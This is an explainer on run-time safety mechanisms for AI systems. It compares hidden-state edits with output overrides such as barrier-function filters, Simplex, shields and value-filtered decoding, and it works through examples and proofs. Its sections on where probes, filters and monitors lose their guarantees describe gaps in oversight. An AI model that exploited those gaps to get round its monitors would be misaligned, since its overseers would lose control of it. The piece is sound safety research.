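# Editing hidden states or overriding outputs: two ways to keep AI systems safe while they run

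## Where a safety mechanism can act in a running system

A run-time safety mechanism changes what an AI system does while the system is working, without retraining it. It can act inside the system's neural network or on the network's output. A hidden-state edit changes the numbers that the network computes on the way to a decision, and the network then finishes its computation as usual. An output override leaves the network alone and changes or replaces an unsafe proposed action or text before it takes effect. The policy is the part of the system that makes the decisions, such as a chatbot's language model or an aircraft's controller.

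Overrides are the older idea. Control engineers have built them for cars, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms, and in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) already described them as becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in autonomous machines. Edits came out of research on large language models, which showed that adding a well-chosen set of numbers to a model's internal activity could change its text. Later work applied edits to robots. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) used one to keep small quadrotor drones from hitting obstacles.

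A run-time mechanism works on top of any safety training, which changes the model's parameters in advance, often by rewarding the responses that people prefer. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) call the assurance from training statistical rather than formal, because the training examples cover only a small sample of the situations a model will meet. Some hostile prompts still produce harmful behaviour in safety-trained language models, and the share that succeed is called the attack success rate. Training can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. For robots, Das and colleagues add that retraining is expensive and may erase skills the policy already had.

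### From camera image to motor command

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put away the dishes. The robot runs π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The paper *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the model in enough detail to follow a single decision. π0.5 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a robot policy that takes images and an instruction and produces motor commands. To build a VLA model, developers usually take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work.

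The robot has two six-jointed arms, a wheeled base and four cameras. π0.5 cuts the camera images into patches. It converts the patches, the words of the instruction and the current joint positions into tokens, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer replaces every token's list with a new one of the same length, mixing in information from the other tokens.

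The hidden state is the set of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as a table X_ℓ with one row per token. The whole computation is then a chain, X_(ℓ+1) = T_(ℓ+1)(X_ℓ), where T_(ℓ+1) is the next layer. The table has no labels, and nobody designed a column for "height of the gripper", although the table may well contain that information.

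π0.5 turns its hidden states into output twice. It first writes a subtask in plain text, such as "pick up the plate". Then a smaller attached network, the action expert, produces an action chunk, a short run of future motor targets. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps, drawing on the main network's hidden states as it goes. In the earlier model *π0* (2024) a chunk held 50 actions, and the action expert accounted for 300 million of 3.3 billion parameters. The newer model that Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, present has an expert of 860 million parameters on a main network of 4 billion.

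Some VLA models have no action expert. One of them, the open-source OpenVLA, predicts its commands one token at a time from the last layer alone. In a model with an action expert, by contrast, the expert's layers draw on the matching layers of the main network, so if the hidden state is edited at layer 9, the unedited states of layers 1 to 8 still feed into the motion.

π0.5 then sends its proposed target positions to the arms 50 times a second, and simple feedback controllers drive each joint towards its target. Black and colleagues added no trajectory planning or collision detection, so nothing checks the model's proposal before the controllers carry it out. An output override would go at that point. After the arms move, the cameras record the changed scene and the loop begins again.

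The two approaches also differ in how often they can act. A hidden-state edit can act only when the network runs, which is once per chunk, though Ai and colleagues note that robots often carry out only part of a chunk before computing a new one. An override can act on every command, which at π0.5's rate means every 20 milliseconds.

### From prompt to text

A language model writes one token at a time. The prompt and the text so far pass through the model's layers, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) treats an answer as a path through the space of possible hidden states, where each new token produces the next point. The hidden state at any token carries information about the question and everything written up to then, so a mechanism that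 reads it can detect a harmful answer well before it is finished.

A developer can hold back a whole text response and check it before the user sees it, a pause that a moving robot arm doesn't allow. An override can also work at a finer grain, by forbidding particular tokens as the model picks them, or at a coarser one, by checking a tool call or a database write before it runs.

Ramnauth and colleagues argue that checking one reply at a time misses a lot, because a conversation can become harmful through a series of replies that each look acceptable. A tutoring program or mental-health chatbot is in a feedback loop with its user, as a robot is with its surroundings, so they prefer to define safety over the whole interaction, as roboticists do.

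### Where a mechanism reads and where it acts

Every mechanism of this kind needs a place to act, and most need something to read. Sorting them by both gives three classes.

| Class | What it reads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state edit | Usually the policy's own hidden state; sometimes nothing | The policy's hidden state |
| Output override | The state of the machine and its surroundings, the proposed action, or the text | The proposed action or text |
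| Mixed filter | A learned internal state, either the policy's or the filter's own | The proposed action or text |

Researchers usually read a hidden state with a probe, a small classifier or regressor that estimates some property from the state's numbers. To build one, they run the policy on many examples, store the hidden states, label each with that property, and train the probe to predict the label from the hidden state. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant.

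The labels can be rough. Tran and colleagues label each response safe or unsafe and give every token in it the same label, so the training set labels even the harmless opening words of a dangerous answer unsafe. For the drones, Das and colleagues label a hidden state unsafe if it falls within a fixed number of time steps before a recorded collision.

The simplest way to act on a hidden state is to add a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes the model's behaviour one way. This needs no probe while the system runs, and it applies the same push to every input. Tran and colleagues criticise this uniform push as coarse and liable to make the model less useful.

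Newer editing methods first read the hidden state, then compute how to change it. In the drone system, a classifier checks the hidden state at each step. If it flags danger, a second small network predicts what the hidden state would be a few steps closer to the crash. This network is trained only on the run-up to collisions. The program replaces the real hidden state with the prediction, so the rest of the policy reacts as though the obstacle were nearer and the drone turns away sooner.

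Buurmeijer and colleagues call a property observable at a layer if one fixed function recovers it from the hidden state for every input, and controllable if one fixed way of changing the hidden state brings the robot's behaviour into a chosen range. They stress that neither implies the other, and that in practice both hold only approximately. Even with an accurate probe, an edit can fail simply because it comes too late. Once the gripper has closed on the rim of a mug, a probe may read that fact perfectly, but no later edit will undo the choice.

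That independence makes mixed filters possible. Some language-model developers use a probe on the hidden states to detect a harmful answer and then block the text, which takes less compute than running a second language model as a checker. In robotics, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) deals with filters that have their own world model, a learned model that predicts how an action will change the model's compressed state. The filter computes this state from camera images, uses it to assess danger, and corrects the robot's action. This lets it cover hazards for which nobody has a usable equation, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

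Most overrides and mixed filters have the same three parts. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines a safety filter as a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, and a rule for replacing the action when it does not. Simplex architectures, shields and control barrier functions are well-known ways to build all or part of such a filter.

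### Guarantee, generalization and verification

An engineer choosing among these mechanisms will want to know what each one can guarantee, how widely that guarantee applies, and how to check it.

A safety guarantee holds only under its assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues describe overrides that are proven to keep a vehicle safe for all time, whatever commands its main controller sends. The proof uses a mathematical model of the vehicle, and they warn that it is invalid once the real vehicle differs significantly from the model.

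Edits can also have guarantees, but these apply to the hidden state rather than to what the system does. Buurmeijer and colleagues compute the smallest change guaranteed to bring a probe's reading inside a chosen interval. Where the arm then moves has to be tested by experiment. Tran and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the learned boundary matches what people mean by unsafe. According to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), monitors with a statistically calibrated rate of warnings have the same limit, because the calibration applies to the monitor's score and does not by itself prove the system safe once conditions shift.

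Generalization covers four kinds of novelty: new inputs, new models, new tasks and new constraints. A probe is specific to one layer of one network, so a new model needs a new probe. An override based on distances and speeds can be reused with any policy on the same robot, but the policy may perform poorly when overridden. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's corrections can push a robot into positions that its training demonstrations hardly covered, where it may be safe but unable to finish the task. The paper proposes training the policy on demonstrations that reach the same goal by different routes.

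Overrides and edits require engineers to verify different things. In commercial aviation, engineers must provide evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, a rate too low to establish by test flights alone. With an override, they check the monitor, the fallback and the model of the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. With an edit, engineers have to check whether the probe is accurate and how the remaining layers respond to a hidden state they might never have received in normal running. Both depend on the particular network, so engineers have to check them again after an update to the policy.

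*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* proposes measuring the share of critical hazards that have a policy-independent barrier, meaning one whose action does not rely on the learned policy. Emergency stops and independently evaluated safety filters count as such barriers. A hidden-state edit cannot, because the edited values still have to pass through the learned policy to become a command. A mixed filter that reads the policy's hidden state is harder to classify, because it acts independently of the policy but depends on it for information.

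### The case for each side

Those who favour overrides argue that nobody can fully verify a large neural network, so the safety of the machine should not depend on it. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the controller was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive. The system needed information about the ground's location and the aircraft's capabilities, but none about the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say that some confidence in the main controller is still necessary even when a filter is in place.

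The fallback also has to be good. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies the same scheme to an AI system's outputs to a person, notes that a filter with a weak fallback has to intervene often and confines the interaction to a smaller range.

Proponents of edits argue that overrides act late. By the time a dangerous command appears, the policy has already settled on a plan, and blocking the command does not supply a better one. Tran and colleagues make this complaint about language-model classifiers that detect harm but offer no route to a safe answer. Proponents say an edit can act before the unsafe plan forms and let the policy produce a sensible alternative itself. Das and colleagues also raise practical objections to overrides. The usual filters for teams of drones solve an optimization problem at every control step and need accurate positions for neighbours and obstacles, which becomes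 a bottleneck as the team grows.

Much of the disagreement is about which hazards people can write down as limits on outputs. A minimum distance from a wall is easy. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested a harder case, in which a robot had to choose between putting a banana or a metal fork in a blender, and the two arm movements were equally harmless as movements. Someone could add an object detector and a rule about metal, but they would then need another rule about plastic bowls and ovens, and more for other kitchen hazards. Even so, Buurmeijer and colleagues claim no safety guarantee for their hidden-state edit and suggest pairing it with an output filter that has one.

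Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) divides safety work in a similar way but does not edit hidden states. The model reasons about common-sense dangers before it acts, and separate low-level systems handle physical dangers such as collisions.

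## What can be proved about overriding outputs

The strongest proofs about overrides deal with physical dangers, because engineers can write equations for both the danger and the motion that leads to it. They usually try to prove forward invariance, which means that a system that starts inside a chosen set of states never leaves it, whatever actions its policy outputs.

The safe set contains only the states from which the system, with the brakes and motors it has, can keep obeying the safety rule for ever. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car still obeys the rule "do not touch the wall", but a collision is now certain, so the safe set excludes this state.

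### The barrier condition

Here x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and u is the command it receives. Engineers describe the safe set with a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. The system has to pass through h = 0 to leave. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved that a system stays inside exactly when h is not falling at the edge (dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0).

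Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge, so it gives a filter no guidance until the last moment. Some early extensions required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which is safe but far too strict, since a robot could then never move closer to an obstacle than it already was. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the condition that replaced it:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a constant gain. The system may approach the edge quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets near, and at the edge the condition becomes Nagumo's. With a constant gain, h can never drop below h(0)e^(−γt), which shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h for which, at every state, at least one available command satisfies the condition.

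To turn this into a filter, engineers need to know how commands affect h. Many machines obey an equation of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes by itself and g describes the effect of the command. The chain rule then gives

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

At any given moment, everything in this inequality except u is a known number, so a flat boundary separates the permitted commands from the forbidden ones. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's proposal by minimising ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the inequality. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for real-time control. If the proposal is already permitted, the filter returns it unchanged.

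The theorem assumes that the function h is a CBF with a continuous derivative and that its gradient does not vanish anywhere on the edge of the safe set. It also assumes that the filtered command is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state produces only a proportionately small change in the command. Under these assumptions, any controller that satisfies the inequality makes the safe set forward invariant. Ames and colleagues add that if the inequality can also be satisfied just outside the set, the same commands bring the system back after noise has pushed it over the edge.

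The continuity assumption is easy to overlook when a neural policy issues its commands in steps. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* gives a discrete-time version, in which the filter requires h at the next step to stay above a limit that depends on the current h. This makes the optimization problem harder, and in general it is no longer a quadratic program.

### A cart and a wall

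Suppose a cart is 2 m from a wall and takes velocity commands. Let h be the distance d to the wall, so that dh/dt = −v, where v is the speed of approach. With a gain of 0.5 per second, the barrier condition becomes v ≤ 0.5d, so at 2 m the cart may approach at up to 1 m/s. If the policy commands 3 m/s, the filter cuts the command to 1 m/s. A command of 0.8 m/s, or any command to reverse, passes unchanged.

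The limit falls as the cart gets closer to the wall. A cart that always moves as fast as the filter allows is 2e^(−0.5t) m from the wall after t seconds, which is about 0.74 m after two seconds and 0.16 m after five. It never reaches the wall, provided the filter updates the limit often enough. If the filter held the initial limit of 1 m/s for two seconds, the cart would touch the wall.

Now suppose the distance sensor reads 0.3 m too far. The filter receives 2.3 m instead of 2 m and allows 1.15 m/s. When the cart touches the wall about four seconds later, the sensor reads 0.3 m and the filter still allows 0.15 m/s. The filter has met the theorem's requirements, and the measured distance has stayed positive. An engineer who knows that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.3 m can make the cart safe by subtracting 0.3 m from every reading. The cart then stops 0.3 m short of the wall when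 the sensor is right, and 0.6 m short when it reads 0.3 m too near.

A real cart also has inertia. Suppose the command sets its acceleration, and the brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Distance alone no longer works as a barrier function, because its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the command. A cart moving at speed v needs v²/(2 × 2) metres to stop, so a suitable function that includes speed is h = d − v²/4. From 2 m away, the fastest safe speed is about 2.8 m/s.

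At 3 m/s the cart needs 2.25 m to stop and has only 2 m, so h = −0.25 and no override can prevent a collision. Full braking, the best possible command, would only reduce the impact speed from 3 m/s to 1 m/s. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) states more generally that no control input can ensure safety once the system is inside the unsafe set. The filter had to intervene while the cart was still at least 2.25 m from the wall.

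The same method works for other machines. Ames and colleagues choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and define h(x) as the smallest safety margin the machine would have during the manoeuvre if it started now. Under mild conditions, this h is a valid CBF. They also describe exponential CBFs, which deal with inertia by limiting the higher derivatives of h. They use these to keep a simulated two-legged robot's feet on stepping stones.

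Finding a good h is usually the hard part. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* reports that no universal formula exists, though there are systematic methods for particular kinds of machine. If the equations of motion are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial h and prove that it is valid at every state, but the search scales poorly with the number of state variables. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes CBFs on an F-16 jet, so they can be used on complex machines despite this difficulty.

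### The safety value function

The obvious way for a cart to avoid a wall ahead is to brake. For a car entering a bend too fast, the best response might be to brake, steer, or do both. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis finds the best escape from every state.

It starts from a margin function l(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative once the system has failed. The safety value function is

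V(x) = the maximum, over all sequences of commands, of the smallest l the system ever reaches

For the cart at 2 m and 2 m/s, the best plan is to brake at once. The cart stops after 1 m, which leaves 1 m to the wall, so V = 1 m. At 3 m/s, V = −0.25 m, counting distances beyond the wall as negative. The states where V is zero or more form the largest possible safe set, because every sequence of commands from any other state ends in failure. A CBF may describe a much smaller set.

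To compute V, a program divides the states into a grid and applies one rule over and over:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(next state) }

A state is therefore only as safe as its present margin or the best state it can reach next, whichever is worse. The program begins with V = l and repeats the rule until the values settle. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, the main example is a car on a small race track. The car has five state variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The computed safe region shrinks away from the edges of the track as the car goes faster.

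The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points along each axis, the cart's two variables need 10,000 grid points and the car's five need ten billion. A six-jointed arm has at least twelve variables, which makes an exact grid impractical. Researchers train neural networks to approximate V in such cases, but a certificate proves safety only if it has the properties the theorem requires, and training alone does not guarantee them.

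Once V is known, a filter can let the policy's commands through while V is above zero and switch to the best escape when V reaches zero. According to *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), a controller that always followed the best escape would never let the system get closer to the boundary, so it would be too restrictive to use as a filter. Newer designs borrow from CBFs and let V fall at a limited rate. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that reachability is less short-sighted than a condition on the present moment because it has a built-in time horizon.

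Experts differ over which kind of filter gives smoother motion. Hobbs and colleagues associate filters that switch with chatter, a rapid flipping between commands, and recommend optimization to avoid it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, attribute chatter to CBF filters too, because small fluctuations in the state near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off. Both can be right, because a correction that is smooth for an exact state may still jitter when the measured state fluctuates.

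### Simplex and its descendants

The Simplex architecture uses an escape that engineers can prove will work, rather than searching for the best one. It has an untrusted controller that normally runs the system, a trusted backup, and a decision module that switches between them. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain it in *Neural Simplex Architecture* with a rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. The backup is certain to work if the rover's braking distance, v²/(2a), is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. States that satisfy this condition make up the backup's recoverable region. At each step, the decision module checks whether the proposed command would take the rover out of that region before the next check, and switches to the backup if so.

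The module has to act at the last check before the cart reaches 2.25 m. If it checks every tenth of a second, a cart moving at a steady 3 m/s covers 0.3 m between checks, so the backup may take over as early as 2.55 m.

In the traditional design, the backup then stays in control permanently, so the rover is safe but never finishes its job. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex architecture can return control to the neural controller. While the backup drives, the neural controller runs in the background, and the system simulates one step of each command the controller proposes. A training algorithm penalises the commands that would have been unrecoverable and updates the controller. The module returns control when the state is far enough from the switching boundary, or when a short simulation predicts no new switch in the near future. The safety proof holds even if the retraining fails, because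 the module keeps checking every command.

One of their experiments shows how a filter can affect what a policy learns. They trained controllers to balance a simulated inverted pendulum and compared two ways of handling unrecoverable commands. Controllers that learned from the backup's replacement commands proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers that were penalized for their own bad commands proposed none. The pendulum is a simple system, but the result is a reason not to train a policy behind a filter that replaces its bad commands without penalizing it.

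Simplex still needs a backup that has been proved safe, and for a complex machine that can be the hardest component to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof. The backup can be another neural network, and it can be wrong. At each step the main controller proposes a command, and the backup adds a series of commands that should bring the system to safety, such as "pull over and stop". The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence would keep the system safe indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence it stored.

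The safety theorem has a short proof. Suppose the system starts with a stored sequence that is safe forever, and the decision module accepts only such sequences. Then at every step the stored sequence is either a new one that has passed the check or the remainder of an old one, so the system always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers produce.

Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is easy to guarantee, since a module that rejected everything would satisfy the theorem. They therefore also prove transparency, which means that the system carries out the main controller's command at every step, provided that safe commands can always follow it, the backup always finds them, and the module accepts every safe sequence. They also simulated 15 F-16s crossing a circle, steered by neural networks that caused a collision when used directly. With the architecture, all the aircraft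 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

The run-time check needs an accurate model of the machine and enough computing power to run that model ahead of time at every step. Jäger and colleagues warn that small onboard computers may miss their deadlines. The safety proof still holds when that happens, but the stored plan takes over each time, so a vehicle with a slow computer would spend much of its time pulling over.

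All these proofs assume that the future is predictable, or at least varies within known bounds. For machines subject to random disturbance, *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021) instead guarantees a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed period. A supervisor estimates this probability and rejects any command that would raise it above the chosen limit. The period cannot be extended indefinitely, because under constant random disturbance the chance of failure grows with time even with the best controller.

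### Building a shield from a rule

Some safety rules concern timing and order, which a fixed region of safe states does not express directly. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) wrote such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds time to ordinary logic. In it, G(p) means that p holds at every step, and X(p) means that p holds at the next step. Their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describes how a computer can turn such a rule into a filter, which they call a shield.

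Their example is a tank that holds 100 litres of hot water. Up to 1 litre drains out each second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The rule about closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

which means that whenever the valve is open and then closes, it stays closed for two more steps.

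A program translates the rules into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that tracks whether the system has broken a rule. The engineers supply a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes everything the environment might do. For the tank, this is how far the water level can rise or fall in a second. The program combines the two into a game with 602 states, in which the environment picks the next water level and the controller picks the next valve position. It then looks for states from which the environment can force a violation. The remaining states are the winning region, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to a state in that region.

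The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing drains. Starting from 93 litres, the level reaches 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100. The 93-litre limit follows from the three-second rule and the flow rates, although nobody wrote it into the rules.

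A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of both kinds. The first is correctness, which means the system never breaks the rule as long as the surroundings behave as the abstraction allows. The second is minimal interference, which means the shield blocks an action only if some behaviour of the surroundings that the abstraction allows could lead from that action to a violation.

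The guarantee holds only while the abstraction covers what the real system does. If a burst pipe drains the tank at 5 litres a second, the proof no longer applies, because the game did not include that situation.

### From commands to text

A language model also chooses from a list of actions, its possible next tokens, and constrained decoding works much like a preemptive shield. Suppose a program needs the model's answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. A parser tracks the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid document. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, then samples as usual from the rest.

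This guarantees that every finished output conforms to the grammar, whatever the model or prompt, although a length limit can still cut an output off halfway. The guarantee is useful for safety when a model controls other software. A developer who leaves the "delete" command out of the grammar knows that the model cannot issue it through that interface. But while a grammar can require the amount of a bank transfer to be a number, it cannot check that the number is right.

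Nobody has a grammar for harmful text, so *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, May 2026) uses a value function instead. For a prompt and the first t tokens of a response, V_t is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the unfiltered model writes the rest. The filter permits only next tokens for which V_t is at least a threshold c, and these tokens keep their relative probabilities.

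The theorem assumes that at least one token passes at every step. Under that assumption, for every partial response the filtered model can produce,

V_t(filtered) ≥ V_t ≥ c

where V_t(filtered) is the probability of a safe ending when the filter stays on. The filter can therefore only improve the chance of a safe response, and that chance never falls below the floor c.

For example, suppose the model has three possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3. The average value is 0.775. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter removes the third token, and the average over the other two rises to about 0.89. Removing the lowest values always raises the average, and the same thing happens at every later step.

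A finished response has a true value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. A filter that used the true value function with any threshold c above zero, and applied it through the last token, would never finish an unsafe response. This is a stronger guarantee than a floor on the value. The filter would not get stuck either, because the value of a partial response is the average over its continuations. If that average is at least c, at least one continuation must also have a value of at least c.

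Nobody has the true value function, however. Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a probe on the language model's hidden states, which makes the system a mixed filter. They trained the probe on verdicts from another language model acting as judge, so harm here means whatever that judge labels unsafe, and the floor holds only as far as the probe predicts the verdicts correctly. The value also covers only a single response, so it cannot capture harm that builds up over a conversation unless the labels reflect it. *Human-AI Safety* describes a hypothetical dialogue in which the AI system should specify a microwave-safe bowl to prevent an accident. A correct estimate of that advice's value has to include what the person will do after reading it.

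Einbinder and colleagues also limit how often the filter disturbs responses that would have been safe anyway. If p is the unfiltered model's probability of answering a prompt safely, the share of safe responses that the filter interrupts is at most

c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p over safe responses

With p = 0.95 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most about 5% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.8 at most about 21%. This proof also needs the true value function. The researchers therefore calibrate the threshold on held-out safe responses, which restores a limit on needless interventions even when the probe is inaccurate but does not help guarantee the safety floor.

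They tested the method on three small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and three public sets of prompts. The table gives the share of responses the judge rated harmless for the unfiltered model, the filtered model, and controlled decoding, an alternative method that makes higher-value tokens more likely without forbidding any.

| Prompt set | Unfiltered | Controlled decoding | Value filter |
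|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The filter's lead over controlled decoding is clear on PKU-SafeRLHF but could be chance on the other two datasets, because both methods' figures have standard errors of about two or three percentage points. The researchers also ran comparisons with random noise added to the value estimates. Across the 15 comparisons with and without noise, the filter did better in 14. Its responses also stayed closer to the original model's than those of any rival method, and were about as helpful.

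With a perfect value function, the last column would read 100%. The missing 6 or 7 points come from errors in the probe, inconsistency in the judge, and a practical limit on how many candidate tokens the program tries. If none of those tokens passes, the program takes the one with the highest estimated value. The same model served as judge in both training and testing, so the figures measure how well the filter satisfies that judge, and people might rate the responses differently.

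### Are proven filters too cautious?

Critics call these methods conservative, and their defenders partly agree. Hobbs and colleagues write that explicitly computed safe sets can be far smaller than the largest possible safe set. In a Simplex system, a safe set that is too small makes the backup take over too soon.

Some of the caution comes from the choice of gain. The cart with velocity control had to slow to 1 m/s because its gain was 0.5 per second. With a gain of 2 per second, it could approach at up to 4 m/s from the same distance, so the 3 m/s command would pass unchanged and the theorem would still hold. The barrier condition itself is not needlessly strict. Ames and colleagues prove that if some controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded set with a suitably smooth edge, the function describing that set satisfies the condition.

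Defenders also reply that a good filter rarely acts, because it blocks only commands that put future safety at risk and leaves the rest to the policy. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies this idea to human drivers in motorsport, with a filter designed to change their actions as little as possible. The paper also describes robots that predict what their filter will do and plan accordingly, so they seldom trigger it. The minimal-interference proof for shields and the transparency theorem for Black-Box Simplex make similar claims precise.

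Having several backup controllers also helps. Jäger and colleagues add them to a Simplex system and work out a recoverable region for each under different conditions. While the robot runs, the decision module uses the region that fits current conditions and can switch between backups. In a test on a real wheeled robot following a path, the system kept a learned controller safe, and its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most.

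These replies are convincing about caution that comes from crude methods, but less convincing about caution that comes from not knowing enough about the system or its surroundings. A shield that interferes as little as possible still guards against everything its abstraction allows, including events that never happen in practice. Similarly, a cart with a poor distance sensor has to stop short of the wall however good its filter is. Only better sensors and models can reduce this kind of caution.

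### What every proof assumes

The filter needs accurate information about the state. Phan and colleagues assume that their controllers have access to the full state, and concede that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls for recent state estimates with justified limits on their error. This is hard for a household robot that works from camera images to meet, because the images don't directly measure the distance to a child's hand. If a filter uses its own world model, the state it has learned must be shown to be accurate.

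It also needs a model of how the state will change. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this a heavy burden, because conventional control theory needs a model too. That is reasonable for an aircraft, whose makers know its dynamics well, but harder to accept for a robot that handles wet dishes, or for a chatbot, where the "dynamics" include the user. Engineers can allow for errors in the model by always assuming the worst possible error within set limits, but they still have to know those limits.

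A safe action must exist at every moment. This is true by definition for a single valid CBF, but it can fail when there are several constraints. If a forklift is closing in behind the cart, one constraint requires the cart to slow down for the wall and another requires it to keep moving, and the quadratic program may have no solution even though each constraint alone is easy to satisfy. Jäger and colleagues list conflicting constraints, limits on the command and solvers that finish too late among the ways a filter can lose its guarantee. *Physical AI* therefore calls for a fallback in case the optimization fails, and that fallback needs its own safety argument.

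Finally, somebody has to write the hazard down as a function h, a margin l, a temporal-logic rule or a grammar, and a proof covers only what they wrote. This works well for walls, water levels and file formats, but badly for kitchen hazards like the fork in the blender. For harmful advice, engineers have to fall back on labelled examples, as Einbinder and colleagues did. Other researchers keep the barrier condition but apply it to a language model's hidden states, where a boundary learned from examples replaces the wall.

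## What can be proved about editing hidden states

A program that edits a hidden state can read every number in it and set each one exactly, whereas a filter on a car or a robot never has such precise information or control. This precision makes some facts about edits easy to prove. For example, researchers can prove that a probe's reading will lie in a permitted range after an edit. Proving that the resulting text or movement will be harmless is much harder, and most existing theorems don't cover it.

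### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

*Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) presents LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), a method meant to keep a language model away from toxic text while changing its hidden states as little as possible. LiSeCo uses a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum w·x of the numbers in the hidden state x.

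Suppose that a high reading means danger and that c is the highest reading allowed. If w·x is at or below c, the program does nothing. Otherwise it needs the shortest vector θ for which w·(x + θ) = c. Only the part of θ that points along w changes the reading, and any other part would lengthen the edit for no benefit. The shortest edit is therefore a multiple of w. Writing it as θ = sw and solving w·x + s‖w‖² = c for s gives

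θ = ((c − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

For example, if a hidden state is x = (2, 1, 1.5) and a probe has weights (3, 4, 0), the reading is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If the limit is 5, then s = (5 − 10)/25 = −0.2, and the edit is (−0.6, −0.8, 0). The edited state is (1.4, 0.2, 1.5), and its reading is exactly 5.

LiSeCo's probe gives a probability that the text is toxic, and the developer chooses the highest acceptable probability, p. If w is defined so that a high reading means harmless text, the probability is at most p exactly when w·x ≥ log(1/p − 1). The same formula then applies with log(1/p − 1) in place of c. The reading must be at least 0 for p = 0.5 and at least about 4.6 for p = 0.01.

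Suppose the real danger in the three-number example also depends on the third number, with a weight of 2. The edit lowers its true value from 13 to 8, which is still well above the limit of 5. The probe nevertheless reads 5 after the edit, because its third weight is zero. The proof is correct about the probe's reading but doesn't cover the real danger.

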